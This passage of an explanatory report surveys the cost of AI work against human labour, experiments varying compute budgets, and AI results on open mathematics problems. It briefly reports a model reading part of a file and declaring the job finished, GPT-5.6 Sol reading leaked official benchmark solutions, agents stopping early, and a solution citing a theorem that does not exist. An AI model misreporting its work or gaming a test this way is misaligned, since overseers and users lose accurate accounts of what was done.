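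It would be much longer if prices fell more slowly. The Epoch AI reply warns that very small models may never make good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

### People and models on the same office work

AI already costs much less than people for simple work. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kinds of tasks that researchers pay people to do in online experiments. The two best models were right 82.5% of the time and cost less than 25 cents a task on average, well below what a person would earn for similar work. A cheaper model was right 78% of the time for three cents a task.

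*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with longer office tasks. It contains 100 requests from office workers to edit or produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The tasks took people 2.3 hours on average without AI. A program checks each finished file against about 20 requirements and deducts points for accidental damage. Files that fail a basic usability check score zero. Five Chinese models and a group of junior workers did the same tasks.

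| | Average score (out of 100) | Cost per task | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.79 | $6.86 | 2.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | $1.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | $0.22 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | $0.77 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | $0.61 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | $1.76 | 2.28 |

The models were between 4 and 32 times cheaper than people, and all but one were much faster. But they did worse work. Two of them scored zero on about half of the tasks, compared with 29% for people.

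The comparison favours people in two ways. Each human score is the best of at least two workers' attempts, but the cost covers only one. That cost is also an estimate, made mostly by experts, of the market price in China. It works out at about $3 an hour, so the models would look even cheaper next to workers with higher wages. However, the benchmark included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which might have scored higher at a higher price.

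A buyer cares about the cost of usable work. GLM-5.2 scored above 50 on 14 of the 100 tasks and people did so on 21, which works out to about $11 per file above 50 for the model and $33 for people. If somebody has to check every file, at the same cost for both, people become cheaper only when a check costs more than about $9. At the benchmark's wages, $9 buys three hours of checking, which is longer than the average task takes. The model is therefore cheaper on this measure, but 50 is an arbitrary standard, and a file that meets it may still need a lot of repair. The model also fell short of that standard on 86 tasks, and the results don't show that more attempts would have fixed them.

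### When automation is worth paying for

Economists used to estimate AI's effect on work mainly by counting the tasks it could do. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) instead asked which tasks were cost-effective to automate with computer vision, software that interprets images.

Several of the same researchers have since extended the approach in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how accurate a vision system each firm should pay for. They cover 420 tasks in 263 occupations, and they surveyed 3,778 people who know the work about how accurate it has to be. Their cost estimates use experiments showing that good accuracy can be fairly cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. They estimate the benefit of each improvement from the human time it saves, since a more accurate system leaves people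 with fewer doubtful cases to settle.

According to one study, individual firms could profitably automate only about 11% of the pay that goes to tasks computer vision could help with. Most of that saving comes from partial automation, where people still do some of the work. The profitable share rises sharply if one supplier can serve the whole economy, because customers share the cost of building the system. If a system costs $100,000 and would save a shop $2,000 a year, no single shop would build it. A supplier with a thousand such customers could charge each of them $500 a year and recover the cost in under three months.

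Language models already work this way, because one model serves millions of customers and each pays only for the tokens used. Li and colleagues expect the profitable share to be considerably larger once language models are included, but their measurements cover only vision. A small firm must still pay the full cost of adapting a general model to its own files and checking that it works.

### Using an expensive model to build a cheap tool

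Even a low price per answer adds up over millions of items. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can avoid that cost by building a cheaper tool, such as a short program or a small model trained on a large model's answers. They gave ten models three jobs: judging how well 2.6 million products matched shoppers' searches, extracting details from 4.8 million product listings, and detecting AI-written text among 5.6 million documents. An agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and the equivalent of 5 million tokens, far too few to process every item directly. It had no correct answers to learn from, and the only large model it could call was itself.

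In the best results, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly on every product match would have cost about $17,273. The tools it built did the whole job for about $26 on average, with a quality score of 0.499 compared with 0.609 for the direct method. On the product listings, the cost fell from $27,914 to about $31, and the score only from 0.483 to 0.461. These costs cover tokens but not the graphics processor, though adding ten hours of one processor would not change the comparison much.

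The saving depends on the number of products. The $26 spent building the tool would have paid for Opus 5 to judge about 4,000 products directly, so the tool would not be worth building for a list of a few hundred. With 2.6 million products, the cost of building it is only a thousandth of a cent per product.

Most attempts went much less well. Each model tried each job twice, and in 48 of the 60 runs the tool did clearly worse than the model that built it. In 31 runs it also did worse than a simple fixed recipe that had the same token budget and used a cheap model to label some of the items, then trained a small model on them. Eight runs used up their tokens without producing a complete set of answers. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read only the first 49 lines of a file, despite a warning that there were more, and reported the job as finished.

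A model's ability to do a task directly was a poor predictor of how well its tool would do it. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally good at extracting product details directly, but their tools scored 0.405 and 0.154. Price was also a poor predictor. GLM 5.3 Flash cost less than a dollar per job and came close to Opus 5, which cost about $29. Removing the token limit helped in some cases. When the researchers reran the 21 runs that had hit it, Opus 5's detector for AI-written text became better than Opus 5 itself. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell short.

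The researchers could tell the good tools from the bad ones because they had the correct answers. A company with two million unlabelled products would first have to label a sample by hand. A thousand labels at 30 seconds each would take a little over eight hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $250, nearly ten times as much as building the tool but still a small fraction of $17,273. The company could reuse the sample to test every tool it builds.

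## Experiments that vary the time or compute allowed

When an AI fails a test with a fixed limit on time or compute, it may have lacked the ability to pass or only needed a higher limit. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the same AI under several limits and recording how its score changes.

### People and agents with equal budgets

In November 2024, METR made an early comparison of AI agents and human experts under different time limits. It used RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a slow program run faster without changing its results. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Both sides spread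 the 32 hours over several attempts and only the best one counted, so the experts' lead at 32 hours came partly from repeated attempts.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr recalls that the RE-Bench scores of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept rising as the agents made more attempts, though more slowly than the experts' scores. The people who built the benchmark had expected the models' scores to level off quickly.

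In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR (2026) still draws agents' scores as flattening sooner than people's, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. In a second note that month, METR (2026) proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. From interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR concluded that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

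METR then had six models work on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR timed the programs again. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work at METR's rate would have gained about 4%. The expenditure horizons were $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

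Those figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs only $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but ignored what people spent on computing. The two contestants said they each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, so including it would probably not change the result much.

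An agent can beat people on a budget of $1,000 and lose to them on $10,000, even though its owner could spend the larger budget on running it ten times. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run searches for the same kinds as the first, after the easy ones have been found, while people keep finding other kinds.

### How METR measures a time horizon

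METR's best-known measurements use human working time to measure how hard a task is, and don't compare budgets directly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.

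METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the time a task takes people, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. For an imaginary agent with h = 2 hours and β = 0.77, the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, and the chance of success on a 12-hour task is about 20%.

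METR estimated that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

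By spring 2026, the test could barely measure the best models. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test has too few long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current set of 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In March, METR (2026) noted that no task is longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

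Other choices change the estimated horizons even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of machine-learning tasks and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range from 22 to 62. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 14.5 hours, about six times METR's. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it. These choices affect the growth rate less. That critique has horizons doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate, and the WeirdML tasks give 4.8 months.

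A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do any 12 hours of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could share them. Reading every letter in an archive would be a short task by this definition, even if it took one person decades. The horizon therefore measures work in which each step depends on what the worker learned from the last, and leaves out much of the work that cheap, tireless AI makes feasible.

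### Raising the token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far extra tokens help with such work, mostly in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that older models soon stopped improving as token budgets grew, while models from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

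At that limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That is only about 20 cents per million tokens, probably because most of the tokens were the agent's own earlier work. The agent rereads this work at every step, and companies usually charge less for reread text than for new output.

AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. Suppose 1% of runs succeed within $1, 30% within $10 and 35% within $50, and every run uses its whole budget. A success then costs $100 with the $1 budget, $33 with the $10 budget and $143 with the $50 budget. The $1 budget stops nearly all runs too early, and the $50 budget mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong.

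AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks with the time a person needs. A task ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the higher limit.

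The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in this set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

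AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts, and its scores were still rising at the limit. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten, and GPT-5.5 three times. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results apply to weakly defended systems.

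A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer Mythos Preview probably because it had few steps left to complete.

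They also gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget or, for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, over the largest budget in common use.

| Benchmark | Usual tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
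| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. That can't explain HealthBench, where a budget about 600 times larger barely raised scores. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Humanity's Last Exam only partly fits this explanation, because the models improved on it without tools. But they could submit many answers, and any right one counted. The gain was 15.5 points when the models learned after each answer whether it was right, and 8.3 when they didn't.

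McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Ten runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) but only slightly better on FrontierMath (65% against 63%), where GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run. That comparison used only twelve problems, but on all five benchmarks newer models gained less from starting again than older ones did. Newer models seem to be getting better at making progress within a single attempt.

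### Are agents patient?

A tireless program can still stop too early or keep repeating itself. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run if a model gave essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Some models did this even after feedback that the answer was wrong. Among the runs that failed despite such feedback, about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro and 86% on FrontierMath ended in repetition with tokens left. On TerminalBench, where the agent sees the result of every command, the figure was 61%.

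METR had to prompt its agents to keep going on the NanoGPT speedrun because agents "often declare completion early when they haven't tried very hard". With that prompting, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Human contestants also gave up on ideas, but they moved on to different ones. One recalled tinkering for about 20 hours before finding anything promising for a single record, and spending about 20 more on dead ends around another.

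Companies now let customers choose how much "effort" a model puts into reasoning. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared these settings on eight models and four benchmarks. Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort. But on tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from 27 cents to $1.24, and the number of model calls per task rose from 15 to 28.

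Part of the extra work was checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both low and high effort, the number of checking steps rose from about 7 to 12. GPT-5.6 Sol also spent more effort looking for existing answers. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro accidentally left the official solutions in the software's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read them on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent gain from harder thinking came from searching more thoroughly for the official solutions.

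Agents also failed at higher effort on some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on TerminalBench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. However, each agent had only one run per task at each setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance. The evidence that higher effort costs more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes results worse.

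Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, because it took about 22 calls to the model instead of 5.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds that the attempt failed. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 89% of tasks this way, compared with 83% when always run at the highest setting, and cost 17% less. The method needs a reliable check, and it gives the model a second attempt at every task it fails, so repetition alone probably accounts for some of the improvement. Asking the models to choose their own effort level from the task description worked no better overall than choosing at random.

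Sun and colleagues also counted the user's waiting time as a cost, priced at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6 Terra on TerminalBench, waiting time made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would lose much less.

### Clean tasks and messy work

These experiments need tasks that an agent can restart many times from the same point, with a score that is easy to calculate. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and the people it times know about as much of the background as a new employee would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too badly written or documented for anyone to use.

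Epoch AI has tried to get closer to real work by testing models on tasks its own staff do, and holding them to the standard it expects of staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in an October round Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

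*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. More time or compute may do little to fix that, because an agent that overrates its first draft has little reason to revise it.

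Long stretches of ordinary office work are also still difficult for most models. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days, handling changing responsibilities under an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 70% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55%, but 13 models completed fewer than 20%.

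Even a simulated workday can be reset, but much real work allows only one attempt. A client who has read a bad proposal will remember it when reading the next one, and an engineer can't rebuild a bridge 500 times to find out which design holds. More time to plan might still help with such work, but curves that count the best of many attempts provide little evidence about it.

Most of these experiments also don't test people working with AI. METR expects that a person who uses an agent well would do better than either could alone at any budget, but it cites evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it. Settling the question would require testing people at several budgets, with and without an agent. METR describes such an experiment as informative but difficult to organise.

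## Evidence from mathematics

Mathematics has long lists of precisely stated, unsolved problems, and computers can check many of the proposed solutions. A company can therefore give a model hundreds of these problems and count how many it solves without hiring hundreds of experts. Few other fields have both a ready supply of problems and such a reliable way to check answers.

The usual verifier is the proof-checking language Lean. If a Lean proof passes the checker, the theorem is true as stated, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Writing the proof in Lean can also take an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 18-page version could cite a deep earlier result,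 which the Lean version had to prove from scratch.

### Forgotten papers and obscure problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed problems across more than a thousand papers, often offering a small prize for a solution. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which by August 2026 listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them still open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the site became a testing ground for AI. People were already making progress on the list. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, in some cases because somebody had found an old proof.

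AI's first successes were also in finding old proofs. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in the literature (*OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). That was much less than Weil had claimed, but it was useful, tedious work that nobody had done.

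In December, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when told that a problem was open, so their prompts made the problems seem easier than they were. Price pasted each solution into a new chat, asked the model to check it, and repeated this until the argument seemed correct. On Christmas morning they announced a proof of Problem 333, but a few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. On January 4 they had a proof of Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

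The mathematician Terence Tao gave an explanation that month. The list includes many obscure problems that few people have ever tried, and many of these have straightforward solutions. No expert would spend a year searching hundreds of them for the easy ones, but an AI can try them all. Most of the new solutions at that stage came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which surprised Bloom but fits Tao's explanation.

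In January, a Google DeepMind team systematically ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The model produced new solutions to four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. So more than two-thirds of its successes were on problems that looked open only because nobody had searched hard enough.

### Success rates when failures count

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) identifies reporting bias as the main problem with the evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computation used. The most useful results therefore come from sweeps with a reported count of the problems the AI tried.

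In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If that means about $300 for each of the 353, the total cost was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved.

Epoch AI ran a harder test, asking Bloom to choose the open Erdős problems he considered both important and difficult, and he picked 68. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Astra's run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

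Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied instructions. It solved three more problems, but by then the total cost had passed $220,000. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, so nearly all the money went on failed ones. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, another in all four, and three others in only some. Most of the remaining 63 problems had two to five attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. A few attempts were enough to show which problems Astra could solve easily, and the extra spending solved few of the rest. Brown and colleagues found the same uneven pattern on much easier problems.

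In the largest sweep, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, which led to the 372 results of October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

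By a very rough estimate, each result used $100 to $1,000 of computation. If each failure cost as much as each success, the total cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes a smaller collection of 49 open problems that mathematicians had contributed to Epoch AI's FrontierMath project. It reports that by autumn 2026, AI had solved five of them alone and another five with human help.

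| Sweep (2026) | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January | 700 Erdős problems | 4, plus 9 old solutions found | 0.6% new |
| DeepMind, May | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra | 68 important Erdős problems | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 open problems | 372, some only in part | 9% |
| FrontierMath open problems | 49 open problems | 10, half with human help | 20% |

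The lists, models and budgets all differ, so the table can't show how fast AI is improving. But even the best systems failed on most of the open problems people gave them.

### First Proof

Open problems are a harsh test, since some may have no solution that anyone could find. The First Proof project instead tests AI on problems that mathematicians have recently solved in their own research but not yet published, so solutions exist but can't have been available to any model.

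*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten research problems, in fields from computability theory to geometry. Each problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none of these models solved any of the ten problems that were kept. The test therefore leaves out the easiest research problems, so its results probably understate what AI could do with a typical one.

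The organisers ran every system themselves, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. One harness, ProofCouncil from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, produced nothing for one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. Thirty experts refereed the resulting 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

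| System | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The cost per problem ranged from $8 to $951. Momus used a different model from the others, and technical faults spoiled part of its run.

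The UCLA harness, built on GPT-5.5 Pro, cost 41 times as much as using that model alone and received passing grades on the same five problems. ProofCouncil, which mainly used the same model, solved two problems that ChatGPT failed. One was about random equations, and ProofCouncil's $313 solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. However, higher spending did not generally accompany better results. ProofCouncil passed all four problems that cost it less than $100, but only two of the five that cost it more than $300. Its most expensive failure was a geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress. Each system had only one run, so luck may explain some of these differences.

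The time people had needed poorly predicted what AI could solve. Two mathematicians had put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind one problem, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. The geometry problem that no system solved had taken its author about two weeks, spending a third of their time on it.

Referees complained that the solutions explained routine steps at length and hard ones too briefly. For the geometry problem, ChatGPT cited a paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, solutions followed a published paper so closely that they reused its labels, and two of them never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would have treated this as plagiarism in a human submission.

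Checking the solutions probably cost more than producing them. The four systems used about $9,100 of computation in total. If each referee spent two days on the work and an expert's time costs $500 a day, the refereeing cost $30,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to First Proof, which used some of it for research grants to the referees. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) calls this absurd for a supposedly neutral test. Because the solutions were anonymous, the referees had little chance to favour one company over another, though the money could still have made them kinder to AI in general.

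A third batch of problems followed in October, with a new scoring system under which wrong solutions could lose points. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed on nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, and three other systems on four, three and none. It warns against combining the two batches into one success rate. Still, AI now seems to solve most problems of this kind, where a short proof exists and the right expert could find it in days or months.

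### Ten results for $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased version of Astra, each of which solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. They included tighter limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, solutions to three Erdős problems, and the first known "non-sofic" group, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000" at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

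Readers disagreed about what that figure covers. SiliconANGLE (2026) took it as the total for all ten results, while the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each. OpenAI refers to the total number of tokens for "these problems", which suggests $200 per result. The figure doesn't seem to include preparing the papers, which people did with the model's help, or translating the proofs into Lean.

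The $200 figure also leaves out failed attempts. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If OpenAI tried a hundred problems at $200 each, the ten results cost $2,000 each with failures included, which is still less than a month's pay for most mathematicians.

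### Does neglect explain the successes?

Tao's explanation fits the early Erdős results well. If it also explained the later ones, AI would succeed mostly on problems that few people had tried, and it still couldn't solve the problems mathematicians care about most.

The August results are a mixed case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that nobody has tackled many open problems directly for years, and that the non-sofic group came from bridging a gap between two earlier papers, so the ingredients were partly in print already, as with the faster 3SUM algorithm. But another of the ten results concerned quantum parallel repetition, which asks how well two players sharing quantum states can do when they play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on that problem as a graduate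 student.

OpenAI's October sweep provides a rough test of whether AI solves problems because people have neglected them. Its 372 results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. The model therefore had results on at least 18% of the top-ranked problems it tried, compared with at most about 8% of the others. If neglect explained its success, the lower-ranked problems should have had the higher rate. However, an AI's ranking of importance is a crude measure, and some of the results are only partial. Famous problems may even be easier for a model in one respect, because people have published many partial results and methods it can build on.

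Results on the FrontierMath problems fit the same pattern, though less clearly. Mathematicians had graded the problems in advance. AI, with or without human help, solved 6 of the 22 rated "moderately interesting", 2 of the 18 rated "solid results", 1 of the 6 rated "major advances" and 1 of the 3 rated "breakthroughs".

Four famous problems are the clearest exceptions to the neglect explanation.

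- **The unit distance problem.** In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI (2026) quotes a reference book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in its field. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.
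- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** Since 2002 this had been a central question about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released a proof in October, with a version in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof on November 20.
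- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.** It held that any smooth space with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere is the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus too. On December 4, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproves it by constructing exceptions.

Mathematicians had worked on all four problems for decades, but they may have neglected some approaches. Most believed that the unit distance conjecture was true, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the conjecture before. An AI that has knowledge of many fields and can pursue unlikely ideas has an advantage in such cases. But Moshkovitz's comment suggests that the Unique Games proof was more than an overlooked combination of known methods.

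Patience alone doesn't explain these results either. If it did, earlier models should have matched them given enough attempts. The best controlled comparison is Epoch AI's. Astra solved one of Bloom's 68 problems in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, while four slightly older models failed at a cost of up to $300 each. The older models had only one attempt each, so they might have solved it eventually, but the difference between zero successes in four attempts and six in six looks much more like greater ability than greater patience.

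The October results also took few repeated attempts. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

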